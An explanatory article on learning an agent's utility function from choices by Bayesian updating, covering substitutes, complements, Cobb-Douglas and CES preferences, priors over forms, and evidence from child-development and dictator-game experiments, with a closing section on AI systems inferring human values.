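# Learning a Utility Function from Choices: Bayesian Updating over Substitutes, Complements and Cobb-Douglas Preferences

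## What does it mean to learn a utility function from choices?

Learning a utility function from choices means watching what someone takes, working out what they value, and using the result to predict what they will take next. Economists do this with consumers, and developmental psychologists study how children do it with the people around them. The *agent* is the one who chooses, and the *learner* is the person or program that infers what the agent values.

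Suppose the agent has to choose between a bicycle frame and a pair of wheels. We can't tell which she prefers from this description alone. She most likely wants a bicycle, so whether she takes the wheels will depend on whether she has a frame at home that they fit. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning Structured Preferences*, use this example to show what earlier models of preference learning left out.

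### Why utility goes to bundles

Economists deal with cases like this by valuing combinations of goods. A *bundle* (A, B) consists of A units of one good and B units of another, and a *utility function* gives each bundle a number, higher for bundles the agent prefers. Suppose A is the number of wheels, B is the number of frames, and a bundle's utility is the number of working bicycles it makes. The bundle (2, 1) then has utility 1, and so does (2, 2), because the spare frame has no wheels. The table shows the result of each choice for an agent, depending on what she already owned.

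| Already owned | After taking two wheels | After taking one frame |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (2, 0), utility 0 | (0, 1), utility 0 |
| one frame | (2, 1), utility 1 | (0, 2), utility 0 |
| two wheels | (4, 0), utility 0 | (2, 1), utility 1 |

The agent is indifferent in the first row, chooses wheels in the second and chooses the frame in the third. Her utility function is the same in each row, and only her starting point changes.

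Giving each good a separate value and adding those values up cannot reproduce this. Suppose a wheel is worth w and a frame is worth f. Two wheels alone make no bicycle, so 2w = 0. A frame alone makes none either, so f = 0. Two wheels and a frame together are then worth 2w + f = 0, but they should be worth 1.

Someone who sees a stranger carry a pair of wheels out of a shop learns very little about how the stranger values wheels in general without also knowing what is in the stranger's garage. Bergen and colleagues note that economists favour bundles partly because they want to follow agents over long periods, during which agents keep adding new goods to the ones they already have.

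### Rankings and sizes

A utility function is *ordinal* if only the ranking it gives matters. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2*, a set of lecture notes on utility theory, describes an agent who ranks coffee above orange juice and juice above tea. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and 100, 2 and 1 represent it equally well. Any transformation that keeps the order, such as squaring positive values or stretching the scale at one end, produces a function that represents the same preferences.

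A ranking does not settle whether the agent would wait thirty minutes for coffee when juice is ready now. That also depends on the sizes of the differences between utilities, and utility that carries this information is called *cardinal*. Gambles are the classic way to show why these sizes matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the orthodox rule for choice under uncertainty, which is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value. Suppose the agent can have either juice for certain or a coin flip between coffee and tea. If her utilities for coffee, juice and tea are 3, 2 and 1, the flip has an expected value of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as the juice, so she is indifferent. If they are 100, 2 and 1, the flip has an expected value of 50.5, so she should strongly prefer it.

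The model of Bergen and colleagues needs cardinal utility, which it infers from the agent's mistakes rather than from gambles. It assumes that she usually picks the better bundle but makes more mistakes when the two bundles are close in utility. Choosing coffee over tea nine times in ten therefore gives the learner some information about how much more she values coffee, whereas always choosing coffee shows only that she prefers it. The assumption about mistakes is convenient but fairly strong. If people also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to how close the options are, such as haste or a confusing menu, the learner will misread those mistakes as evidence about differences in utility.

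The bicycle example already included an implicit cardinal claim of this kind. Counting working bicycles makes the step from one bicycle to two as large as the step from none to one, but for most people the second step is surely smaller. Utilities of 0, 1 and 1.1 for none, one and two bicycles would rank the bundles the same way but predict much less reliable choices between one bicycle and two.

### Bayes' rule

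The learner begins with several hypotheses about what the agent values and some degree of belief in each. After observing a choice, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update those beliefs. *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment by Kushnir and colleagues that makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Three- and four-year-olds saw a box of toys, and a puppet named Squirrel looked into it and picked out five, all red discs. For one group of children the box held only red discs, for another half the toys were blue plastic flowers, and for a third 82% were flowers and 18% were discs.

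Take just two hypotheses, a simplification that Lucas and colleagues do not make themselves. On the first, Squirrel likes red discs and takes one whenever he can. On the second, he doesn't care and grabs whatever comes to hand. The *prior* is the learner's probability for each hypothesis before seeing any choice; let it be 0.5 for both. The *likelihood* is the probability that a hypothesis gives to what the learner saw. When Squirrel takes one disc from the half-and-half box, the likelihood is 1 on the first hypothesis and 0.5 on the second. The *posterior* is the learner's probability afterwards, and Bayes' rule says how to get it:

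posterior of a hypothesis = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

For the hypothesis that Squirrel likes discs, this gives (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.67. This posterior is the prior for the second disc, and the probability rises to 0.80, 0.89, 0.94 and 0.97 after the second, third, fourth and fifth discs. The calculation assumes that the box holds so many toys that removing a few does not change the proportions. Updating on all five discs at once gives the same answer, since an indifferent Squirrel would pick five discs in a row with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

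A choice is evidence about preferences only to the extent that the hypotheses assign it different probabilities. Suppose the Squirrel draws five discs in a row from a box. If discs are scarce in the box, an indifferent Squirrel would do this about twice in ten thousand tries, so the posterior probability that the Squirrel prefers discs is practically 1. If the box holds only discs, both hypotheses give the draws a likelihood of 1, and the posterior stays at the prior of 0.5.

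The conclusion also depends on the prior. A learner who started with a probability of only 0.1 that a puppet likes discs would reach 0.78 after five discs from the half-and-half box, instead of 0.97.

The experimenters asked each child twice to give Squirrel the toy he liked from a choice of three. On average, children who had seen the all-disc box handed over the familiar toy 0.96 times out of 2, those with the half-and-half box 1.29 times, and those with the box of mostly flowers 1.67 times. Bayes' rule predicts this order, but two hypotheses are too crude to predict the amounts, because Squirrel may like discs a little or a lot. Lucas and colleagues let the strength of the preference vary continuously, and their predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93, which is a good fit, though it rests on three groups of children.

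Their one clear error was for the all-disc box. Guessing among three toys would give 0.67 out of 2, so the children had drawn some conclusion from choices that should have been uninformative. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children thought Squirrel was free to want something else, and so had passed over toys that were not in the box. When the researchers added one such unseen toy to the options in each of Squirrel's choices, the correlation rose to 0.95. The likelihood of a choice depends on what else the learner thinks the agent could have chosen.

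### Few choices and many utility functions

With two hypotheses and a box of known contents, five observations are nearly enough to identify the right hypothesis. Learning from choices between bundles is harder, because a single choice can be fully consistent with different utility functions. Suppose a man at a jumble sale chooses four wheels and two frames over five wheels and one frame at the same price. He may be building bicycles, since the first lot makes two and the second makes one. Or he may be a welder who wants the steel in the frames and has no use for the wheels.

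Now the seller offers him either two wheels and four frames, or six wheels and three frames. A bicycle builder would take the second lot because it makes three bicycles instead of one, while a welder would take the first for the extra frame. So two utility functions can fit every choice the learner has seen and still predict different next choices. There are countless others, such as one where a frame is worth three wheels to him, or ten.

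More choices would help, but Bergen and colleagues point out that past choices never fully determine an individual's preferences. The agent will never have been offered every bundle, and if the agent sometimes makes mistakes, any single choice may have been one. In everyday life, the learner usually has to predict from at most a handful of observations.

Bayes' rule suits this predicament because it does not force the learner to choose between the hypotheses. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the rule as the optimal solution to problems in which the data cannot distinguish between the hypotheses. At the jumble sale, a learner who thought bicycle builders twice as common as welders would still think so after the first choice, which both were sure to make. It would therefore assign a probability of two thirds to the man taking the six wheels and three frames.

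Learning preferences from choices assumes that the agent acts, at least roughly, to get what she wants. Bergen and colleagues call this the principle of rationality, and they describe preference learning as inverting it, which means asking which preferences would have made her actions sensible. They say that models of this kind describe ordinary observers as using the principle to interpret other people, without claiming that people really are rational. That is enough for a psychologist describing how observers think, but a learner trying to find the agent's actual preferences needs the principle to be roughly true of her. If her behaviour strays far from her preferences, inverting the principle will give the wrong ones.

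### Where the model came from

The general approach is older than its use in psychology. Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, trace it to the economist Daniel McFadden's 1973 work. McFadden's models assume that an agent assigns a utility to every option and makes choices that depend on those utilities, with some randomness. A statistician who sees enough choices can then recover the utilities. Jern and colleagues contrast this with methods that infer preferences directly from the features of a decision, without modelling how the agent decides.

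In 2007, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe applied a version of this idea to understanding goals and called it inverse planning. As Bergen and colleagues describe the model, the learner sees an agent partway along a route and infers which of several places it is heading for. The learner assumes that the agent moves efficiently, so a goal becomes more probable when the path so far would be a good way to reach it. The model links preferences to behaviour in a sophisticated way, but it represents the preferences themselves only as a ranking of goals from best to worst.

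Two years later Lucas and colleagues gave a richer account of preferences, in which each object has or lacks certain features, the agent attaches a value to each feature, and the object's utility is the sum of those values. The learner can then predict choices among objects it has never seen the agent choose, as long as their features are familiar. But a sum fails for the bicycle. A modeller could add "complete bicycle" as a further feature, but would then have to know beforehand which combinations matter. Quantities would still be a problem, since a fourth wheel is worth a good deal to the owner of two frames and nothing to the owner of one.

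Bergen and colleagues presented their answer in August 2010, at the annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society in Portland, Oregon. They kept the Bayesian inference but changed what the learner has hypotheses about, borrowing three standard utility functions over bundles of goods from microeconomics: one for goods that can replace each other (*substitutes*), one for goods that are useful only together (*complements*), and one, named *Cobb-Douglas*, for goods that are most valuable in a mix, though more of either still helps. The first is essentially the sum that Lucas and colleagues used, with amounts of goods in place of features, so the older model is a special case of the newer one. The method also works with any other utility function that has adjustable parameters.

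The paper also claims that people are "intuitive economists" who represent other people's preferences in just this way, and the authors tested this psychological claim on adults. The procedure could be a sound way to infer preferences even if nobody's mind runs it, and an experiment on human judgements mainly provides evidence about whether people's minds do.

Owain Evans, a co-author of the paper, continued the work in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015). He starts with what "preference" should mean if choices are to be the evidence for it. He separates actual preferences from informed ones, and basic preferences from derived ones. The bicycle can illustrate both distinctions. If an agent buys wheels because she mistakenly believes they fit her frame, her preference for them is actual but not informed, since she would drop it if she knew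 they didn't fit. It is also derived rather than basic, because she wants wheels only in order to ride.

His second chapter is about agents whose choices misrepresent what they value because their beliefs are false or their plans are inconsistent over time. Evans later studied this problem as it applies to machines, in a project for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. One of the project's questions was whether an AI system could learn all of human values this way.

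In the third chapter, Evans returns to combinations of goods. Using simple functional forms from microeconomics, including substitutes and complements, Evans implements Bayesian inference for an agent who chooses between combinations, then compares the procedure with empirical data from two applications.

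## How do substitutes, complements and Cobb-Douglas preferences differ?

The three forms differ in how much one more unit of a good is worth to someone who already has some of the other good. Bergen and colleagues give each form a formula with one adjustable number, the *weight* α, between 0 and 1.

Economists often draw such formulas as *indifference curves* on a graph with the amount of A along the bottom and the amount of B up the side. Each curve joins bundles that the agent likes equally.

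### Substitutes

u(A, B) = αA + (1−α)B

Two brands of cherry soda are substitutes for someone who just wants cherry soda. Each can of the first brand adds α to her utility and each can of the second adds 1−α, however many cans of either she already has. If α is 0.5, she will swap one brand for the other can for can. If the first brand's cans are twice the size of the second's, α is 2/3, and one of them is worth two of the second brand's.

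An agent who sees two goods as perfect substitutes is always willing to exchange them at the same rate, so her indifference curves are parallel straight lines. She spends her whole budget on the good that gives her more utility per pound. The textbook section *12.4 Examples* uses a colour-blind shopper choosing between red and green shirts, who should spend his entire income on whichever colour is cheaper.

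### Complements

u(A, B) = min(αA, (1−α)B)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. For bicycles, with A as wheels and B as frames, α has to be 1/3, so utility is min(A/3, 2B/3). Two wheels and one frame give min(2/3, 2/3), or 2/3. A third wheel raises the first number to 1, but the second is still 2/3, so utility stays at 2/3. Wendner's *A Note on Perfect Complements* gives the general rule that an extra unit of a good adds its full weight to utility while that good is the scarce one, and nothing otherwise.

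Multiplying these utilities by 1.5 gives the number of bicycles, at least when the parts make whole ones. But the formula also gives one wheel and one frame a utility of 1/3, half that of a complete bicycle, even though they don't make a bicycle anyone can ride. The formula assumes that goods can be divided into any amount, which is more realistic for flour and butter than for wheels and frames.

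Indifference curves for perfect complements are L-shaped. If the agent has two wheels and one frame, extra wheels alone move her along the flat arm of the L and extra frames alone move her up the vertical arm, so neither makes her better off. With a limited budget, she therefore buys a bundle at the corner of an L, where she has no unused wheels or frames.

Suppose wheels cost £30 and frames £60. The two wheels and one frame for a bicycle cost £120, so a buyer with £240 buys four wheels and two frames. If the price of a frame rises to £180, the parts for a bicycle cost £240, and she buys two wheels and one frame. *12.4 Examples* simplifies the problem in the same way, treating the two goods as a single composite good with its own price.

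### Cobb-Douglas

u(A, B) = A^α · B^(1−α)

Bergen and colleagues illustrate this form with John, who is booking a Caribbean holiday with A days on the beach and B days on a cruise. If α is 0.5, his utility is the square root of A × B. With four cruise days already booked, a second beach day raises his utility from 2 to 2.83, while a ninth raises it from 5.66 to 6. Each extra beach day increases his utility, but by less than the one before unless he also adds cruise days.

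The indifference curves are smooth and bow towards the origin. At any point, a small amount of beach time is worth αB / ((1−α)A) times as much cruise time. With α at 0.5 and five days of each, John would trade them one for one. With eight beach days and two cruise days, he would give up about four hours of beach time for one more hour of cruise time.

The curves never touch the axes, because a bundle that lacks either good has a utility of zero. *12.4 Examples* notes that a buyer with these preferences always buys some of each good. In the holiday example, Bergen and colleagues say only that a whole holiday on the beach might get boring, but under the formula, ten days on the beach with no cruise are exactly as good as no holiday at all.

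With Cobb-Douglas preferences, the agent spends a share α of her budget on the first good and the rest on the second, whatever the prices. If John has £1,200 for cruise days and beach days and α is 0.5, he spends £600 on each. When both cost £100 a day, he books six of each. If the price of a cruise day rises to £200, he books three cruise days and still books six beach days.

### What the weight means

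With complements, the ideal bundle has αA equal to (1−α)B, so the ratio A:B is (1−α):α. With Cobb-Douglas preferences and equal prices, the agent buys A and B in the reverse ratio, α:(1−α). The same 2:1 ratio therefore implies α = 1/3 for a buyer who wants two wheels per frame and α = 2/3 for a holidaymaker who books two beach days per cruise day.

The reversal is easier to remember in terms of what α measures in each case. With complements, α is how much each unit of A contributes, so the agent needs fewer units of A when α is higher. With Cobb-Douglas preferences, α is the share of her money the agent spends on A. Substitutes have no ideal ratio, and α/(1−α) is the number of units of B that would replace one unit of A.

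A learner who doesn't know α needs a prior on it, and a prior that is reasonable for one form can be silly for another. Bergen and colleagues use the same prior for all three, a distribution called Beta(2,2), which peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. It is symmetric, so the reversal does no harm by itself. But it gives a probability of about 0.26 to α being above 2/3, which means something different in each case:

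- For the holiday, John would spend more than two thirds of his budget on the beach, which is perfectly ordinary.
- For the soda, one can would be worth more than two cans of the other brand, which seems unlikely if the cans are the same size.
- For the bicycle, the buyer would want more than two frames for every wheel, which is absurd.

Using the same prior on α for all three forms keeps the model simple, but a learner who knows anything about the goods would do better to set a separate prior for each form.

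### Four bundles compared

Bergen and colleagues told participants that John had chosen three beach days and four cruise days over four beach days and two cruise days. He then had to choose between five beach days with five cruise days and eight beach days with two cruise days. The table gives the utility of all four bundles under each form, at three values of α.

| Form | α | (3, 4) | (4, 2) | (5, 5) | (8, 2) |
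|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.25 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Substitutes | 0.75 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 5.00 | 6.50 |
| Complements | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Complements | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Complements | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.25 | 3.72 | 2.38 | 5.00 | 2.83 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.5 | 3.46 | 2.83 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
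| Cobb-Douglas | 0.75 | 3.22 | 3.36 | 5.00 | 5.66 |

Complements with α at 0.25 rank the four bundles exactly as substitutes do with α at 0.75. In both cases the agent likes bundles with plenty of beach days, because she needs three for every cruise day (complements) or values each one as much as three cruise days (substitutes). John's first choice, (3, 4) over (4, 2), requires α to be below about 0.67 for substitutes or below about 0.71 for Cobb-Douglas, but above 0.4 for complements.

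Substitutes and Cobb-Douglas preferences give almost the same utilities for the balanced bundle (3, 4). They differ much more on (8, 2), because the Cobb-Douglas formula penalises the shortage of cruise days.

The complements utilities are also much smaller, partly because of an arbitrary choice in how the formula is written. The scale still matters, because the agent makes more mistakes when the gap between two utilities is small. With α at 0.25, the gap between (5, 5) and (4, 2) is 2.5 for substitutes and 0.25 for complements. Under the noise setting that Bergen and colleagues chose, the agent would practically never get this choice wrong for substitutes, but would do so roughly one time in forty for complements.

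### Substitutes and complements in the market

Economists also use "substitutes" and "complements" to describe demand. In this sense, two goods are substitutes if people buy more of one when the other rises in price, and complements if they buy less. To compare the two meanings, suppose an agent with α = 0.5 has £120 to spend. Good A costs £10, and the price of good B rises from £5 to £20.

| Form | Buys when B costs £5 | Buys when B costs £20 | Demand for A |
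|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | (0, 24) | (12, 0) | rises |
| Complements | (8, 8) | (4, 4) | falls |
| Cobb-Douglas | (6, 12) | (6, 3) | stays the same |

The two meanings agree for the first two forms, and Cobb-Douglas goods are neither substitutes nor complements in the market sense. But the market sense is much looser. Coffee and milk are complements in the market if people buy less milk when the price of coffee rises, even though nobody needs the two in a fixed ratio. The substitutes formula describes an extreme case in which demand jumps from one good to the other all at once. If the price of B had risen only to £9, the agent would still have bought no A.

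The market sense also mixes preferences with the effect of having less to spend. Wendner shows that a buyer of complements who received enough extra money to make up for a price rise would buy exactly what she bought before. She buys fewer wheels when frames become more expensive only because her money buys less. Purchases at several prices can still help a learner tell the forms apart, since each predicts a different response.

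### One family for all three forms

Many pairs of goods fall somewhere between these forms. Economists cover the whole range with a formula called *constant elasticity of substitution*, or CES:

u(A, B) = (αA^ρ + (1−α)B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The new parameter ρ can be any number up to 1 except 0, where the formula must be replaced by its limit. The *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1−ρ), measures how readily the agent switches between the goods when prices change. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in the price of A relative to B makes her cut the ratio of A to B in her basket by about 2%.

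When ρ is 1, the powers disappear and the formula is the one for substitutes, with infinite elasticity. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas, with an elasticity of 1. This is because A^ρ is close to 1 + ρ·ln A when ρ is small, so the sum inside the brackets is close to 1 + ρ(α·ln A + (1−α)·ln B). The logarithm of the whole formula is the logarithm of that sum divided by ρ, which approaches α·ln A + (1−α)·ln B, the logarithm of A^α · B^(1−α).

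Values of ρ between 0 and 1 can also be useful. With ρ and α both at 0.5, ten beach days without a cruise have a utility of 2.5, compared with 5 for five days of each. If a holiday spent only at the beach is boring but still worthwhile, this describes it better than Cobb-Douglas does.

As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the elasticity falls to 0, the goods become complements, and utility tends to min(A, B), without any weights. If A is the smaller amount, the formula equals A · (α + (1−α)(B/A)^ρ)^(1/ρ). The term (B/A)^ρ tends to 0, which leaves A · α^(1/ρ), and α^(1/ρ) tends to 1 for any α above 0. The table shows this convergence for the utility of eight beach days and two cruise days.

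| ρ | Elasticity | Utility at α = 0.25 | Utility at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 3.50 | 6.50 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.46 | 4.57 |
| −10 | 0.09 | 2.06 | 2.30 |
| approaching −∞ | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

This result surprises economists too. In *Chapter 3, Page 123, and Exercise 3.15*, a query to a textbook's corrections forum, Klaus (2000) called it counterintuitive and asked why the weights did not fix the ideal ratio. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) correctly describes the limit as a case where the agent needs the goods in a specific proportion, but in its version of CES that proportion is always one to one. This version can represent a bicycle buyer only if the learner counts wheels in pairs, which requires knowing the ratio beforehand.

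Putting the weights inside the powers solves this problem:

u(A, B) = ((αA)^ρ + ((1−α)B)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Wendner proves that this version tends to the weighted minimum by bounding it above and below. Let m be the smaller of αA and (1−α)B. When ρ is negative, m^ρ is the larger of the two terms, so their sum lies between m^ρ and 2m^ρ. The utility therefore lies between m · 2^(1/ρ) and m. At ρ = −10 it is within 7% of m, and it approaches m as ρ tends to −∞.

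But with the weights inside the powers, the sum must be halved to get a sensible limit at ρ = 0. That limit is proportional to the square root of A × B, so the agent splits her money evenly whatever α is. Neither version covers all three forms with their weights intact. To cover them all, a learner needs two weights, one inside the powers and one outside.

With CES, a learner can replace a prior over three forms with a prior over ρ, which also covers everything in between. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (Barlas and Salako, 2025) uses a model of this kind, in which a person compares two baskets of three goods on a sliding scale. Its prior treats all values of ρ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This range runs from Cobb-Douglas to substitutes but leaves out complements, so no number of observations could lead the learner to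 conclude that the goods are complements.

A uniform prior over ρ is impossible because ρ has no lower bound. One solution is to put the prior on 1/(2−ρ) instead, which is 0 for complements, 1/2 for Cobb-Douglas and 1 for substitutes. But a smooth prior gives each of these three values a probability of zero, so a learner who is sure that a frame is useless without wheels has to put some probability directly on complements. A short list of forms is also easier to connect to everyday knowledge, since most people know that wheels and frames go together but have no opinion about ρ.

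## Where does the learner's prior over forms come from?

A learner who knows that wheels and frames go together has a belief about the form of the agent's utility function. If it also expects two wheels per frame, it has a belief about the weight. The prior therefore has two layers, one that gives each form a probability and one that spreads this probability over the possible weights:

P(form, α) = P(form) × P(α | form)

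For the second layer, Bergen and colleagues use Beta(2,2), whose density at each weight α is 6α(1−α). This puts about 69% of the probability between 0.25 and 0.75. A learner who began by thinking every bias of a bent coin equally likely should hold this same distribution after seeing one head and one tail, so a few clear observations can outweigh it.

Bergen and colleagues chose this prior from the family Beta(a, a), which they varied from flat at a = 1 to strongly peaked at a = 10, where about 98% of the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75. They chose a = 2 because it helped the model match their participants' judgements, and the worst setting in that range had more than twice the error of the best. So Beta(2,2) at most describes what adults expect other people's weights to be, rather than how real weights vary.

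They leave the first layer outside the model and don't try to explain how an observer knows, before any choice, which form applies. For their experiment they set the prior themselves, giving nearly all the probability to complements in the stories they had written about complements, and doing the same for the other two forms. A learner working alone has to get these probabilities from somewhere else.

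### What the goods do

According to Bergen and colleagues, the right form depends on the causal relations between the goods and on the agent's goals. Wheels and frames are complements for someone who wants to ride but closer to substitutes for a scrap dealer, who can sell either for its metal. A learner who knows how bicycles work therefore still needs a probability for each goal:

P(form) = sum over goals of P(goal) × P(form | goal)

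If two thirds of the people buying bicycle parts want to ride and the rest want scrap, the prior is 2/3 for complements and 1/3 for substitutes. Causal knowledge also helps set the weight α, because a learner who knows that a bicycle has two wheels can put it close to 1/3 for the riders.

This works less well for John's holiday. Whether he would prefer a mix of beach and cruise to ten days of either depends on how quickly he gets bored, not on anything about beaches and cruises, so the learner needs to know something about people to guess his preference.

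Bergen and colleagues suggest future experiments that spell out the causal structure of each story, so that participants don't rely on what they already believe about the goods. These could show whether people can work out the form from causal facts or only remember it for familiar goods.

### How common each form is

A learner that has watched many other agents can use the frequency of each form among them as its prior for a new agent. If it doesn't know the frequencies in advance, it can learn them with a *hierarchical prior*, which includes a prior over the share of the population that has each form. Each agent the learner watches is evidence about these shares.

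Suppose a travel agent has seen enough bookings from 27 regular customers to be sure of each one's form. Seventeen have Cobb-Douglas preferences, eight treat beach and cruise days as substitutes, and two treat them as complements. Before she met any of them, she thought every possible split of the population between the three forms was equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a new customer has a given form is then that form's count plus one, divided by the total number of customers plus three. Her prior for John, who is new, is therefore 18/30 for Cobb-Douglas, 9/30 for substitutes and 3/30 for complements. Before she had any customers, the same rule gave each form 1/3.

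Real customers' choices rarely show their form with certainty. The learner therefore has to infer each customer's form together with the share of customers who have each form, and each inference affects the other. If a customer's bookings fit Cobb-Douglas and complements equally well, the travel agent should count her mostly as Cobb-Douglas, because most other customers are.

The learner can treat the weights in the same way, using a hierarchical prior to infer their spread across agents as well as their average. The spread determines how much the learner should expect a new agent to resemble the old ones. If twenty bicycle buyers have weights near 1/3, the next buyer's weight will probably be near 1/3 too, but if twenty holidaymakers have weights scattered from 0.2 to 0.9, the next one's could be almost anywhere.

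Bergen and colleagues point out that their model is a version of the *mixed multinomial logit* used in econometrics, in which people's tastes follow some distribution. Econometricians usually estimate that distribution from many people's choices, whereas Bergen and colleagues fix it beforehand.

### How people divide money

Some of the clearest evidence about how common each form is comes from experiments in which good A is money for the participant and good B is money for a stranger. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. A token could be worth more to one of them than to the other. The table shows how many of 40 tokens each type of agent would pass to the stranger in two of the decisions, with α at 0.5 for the three forms.

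| Type | Token worth 3 points kept, 1 passed | Token worth 1 point kept, 3 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Substitutes | 0 | 40 |
| Complements | 30 | 10 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 20 | 20 |
| Average student | 8.0 | 12.8 |

A selfish agent has a substitutes utility function with α = 1. With α = 0.5, an agent with substitutes preferences wants the largest total payoff, regardless of who gets it, while an agent with complements preferences wants equal payoffs. Each student made eight or eleven decisions, and the experimenters paid out one of them, chosen at random, at ten cents a point.

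For 43% of the students, choices fitted one of the first three types exactly. Forty students were selfish, 25 always equalised the payoffs (complements), and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them (substitutes). Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest type, which brought the shares to 47.2% selfish, 30.4% complements and 22.4% substitutes.

These shares don't include Cobb-Douglas because it wasn't one of the types used to classify students. When Andreoni and Miller fitted a CES function to the students whose choices only roughly fit complements preferences, they found an elasticity of substitution of 0.74, which is closer to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1 than to the perfect-complements value of 0. The 30.4% figure therefore probably overstates how many students had perfect-complements preferences.

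Andreoni and Miller then used the shares much as a learner would use a population prior. They predicted what each type would do in other experiments and weighted the predictions by how common the types were. The results came close to the average amounts given away in four other studies. They also predicted that between 6% and 22% of players would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate. In one of their earlier experiments, 20% had cooperated, though a range that wide is not a demanding test.

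Xue and Ohtsubo (2020), in *Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game*, repeated the experiment twice with students in Japan. The most anyone could receive from a single decision was 320 yen in the first study and 1,600 yen in the second, which was similar to the American stakes.

| Study | Selfish | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Miller | 47.2% | 30.4% | 22.4% |
| Xue and Ohtsubo, small stakes | 15.6% | 72.7% | 11.7% |
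| Xue and Ohtsubo, larger stakes | 32.8% | 50.0% | 17.2% |

A learner who used the American shares as its prior in Japan would have badly underestimated how many people wanted equal payoffs. Xue and Ohtsubo can't say whether the difference comes from culture, stakes or the American students' training in economics, because they didn't vary these separately. This difficulty is general to population priors, because an agent belongs to many populations and the learner has to decide which of them to base the prior on.

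Andreoni and Miller had eight or eleven decisions per student, so they had to pool students to estimate CES functions. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, a working paper later published in the *American Economic Review*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) had 76 Berkeley undergraduates make 50 decisions each by picking points on a graph with a mouse. That was enough to estimate ρ and α for each student separately. The researchers set aside students who were always selfish or very inconsistent, which left 45. Two had preferences close to substitutes, five to Cobb-Douglas and two to complements. The other 36 fell in between, 22 on the substitutes side of Cobb-Douglas and 14 on the complements side.

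Pure types are just as rare outside universities. *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2016) reports the same kind of experiment, run online with 1,002 American adults. Of these, 85 equalised payoffs, 81 were selfish and only two maximised the total. An earlier version, *The Distributional Preferences of Americans* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2014), also counts three people with equally weighted Cobb-Douglas preferences. Yet the median ρ in the 2016 version was −0.18, fairly close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 0. For dividing money, then, a smooth prior over ρ looks better than a short list of forms, though this may not hold for goods such as wheels and frames.

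Beta(2,2) would also be a poor prior for the weight here. The 2016 estimates put α between 0.45 and 0.55 for 31% of people and above 0.95 for 16%. Beta(2,2) assigns these ranges probabilities of only 15% and 0.7%. It also implies that half of all people care more about a stranger's money than their own.

Knowing someone's age, sex, education or income would not narrow the prior much, since such characteristics explained only about 4% of the variation in either parameter in the 2016 study. A person's past choices are far more informative. Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues (2023), in *The distributional preferences of Americans, 2013–2016*, found that individuals' preferences in 2013 strongly predicted their preferences three years later.

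### The agent's other values

Sometimes the learner has no past choices between the goods in question but knows other things the agent cares about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that this knowledge can be enough. The paper concerns AI systems that learn human values from behaviour. People never get the chance to show many of the things they care about, so the system has to predict most of their values from a small sample. The paper calls this the *value generalization problem*.

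For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the man doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He inferred this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health, rather than from anything the cousin has done around scorpions.

De Font-Reaulx says that population statistics can't supply the prior alone. Spotify can use them to predict whether someone will like a band she has never heard. But many values depend on circumstances too personal to have a close match in the data, and some outcomes, such as a new kind of catastrophe, have never happened to anyone.

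His alternative is to treat most values as means to more basic ones. The value of an outcome is whatever it is worth for its own sake, plus the difference it makes to the other things the agent values:

V(o) = r(o) + sum over other outcomes x of Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of the outcome o for its own sake. The impact on x is the expected value of how x turns out if o happens, minus its expected value if o doesn't. His example is Miriam, who is considering a flu vaccination. Suppose catching flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it 0, and she believes the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so the vaccination is worth 6 to her, even if she has no feelings about vaccination itself.

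De Font-Reaulx doesn't discuss substitutes or complements, but the same reasoning can produce them. Suppose Miriam wants bicycle parts only so she can ride to work, which is worth 10 to her. A pair of wheels is worth 10 if she has a frame, because it raises her chance of riding from 0 to 1, and nothing if she doesn't. The learner can therefore work out that the parts are complements for her without seeing her choose any. If she were collecting scrap, each part would be worth the value of its metal whatever else she had, and the parts would be substitutes.

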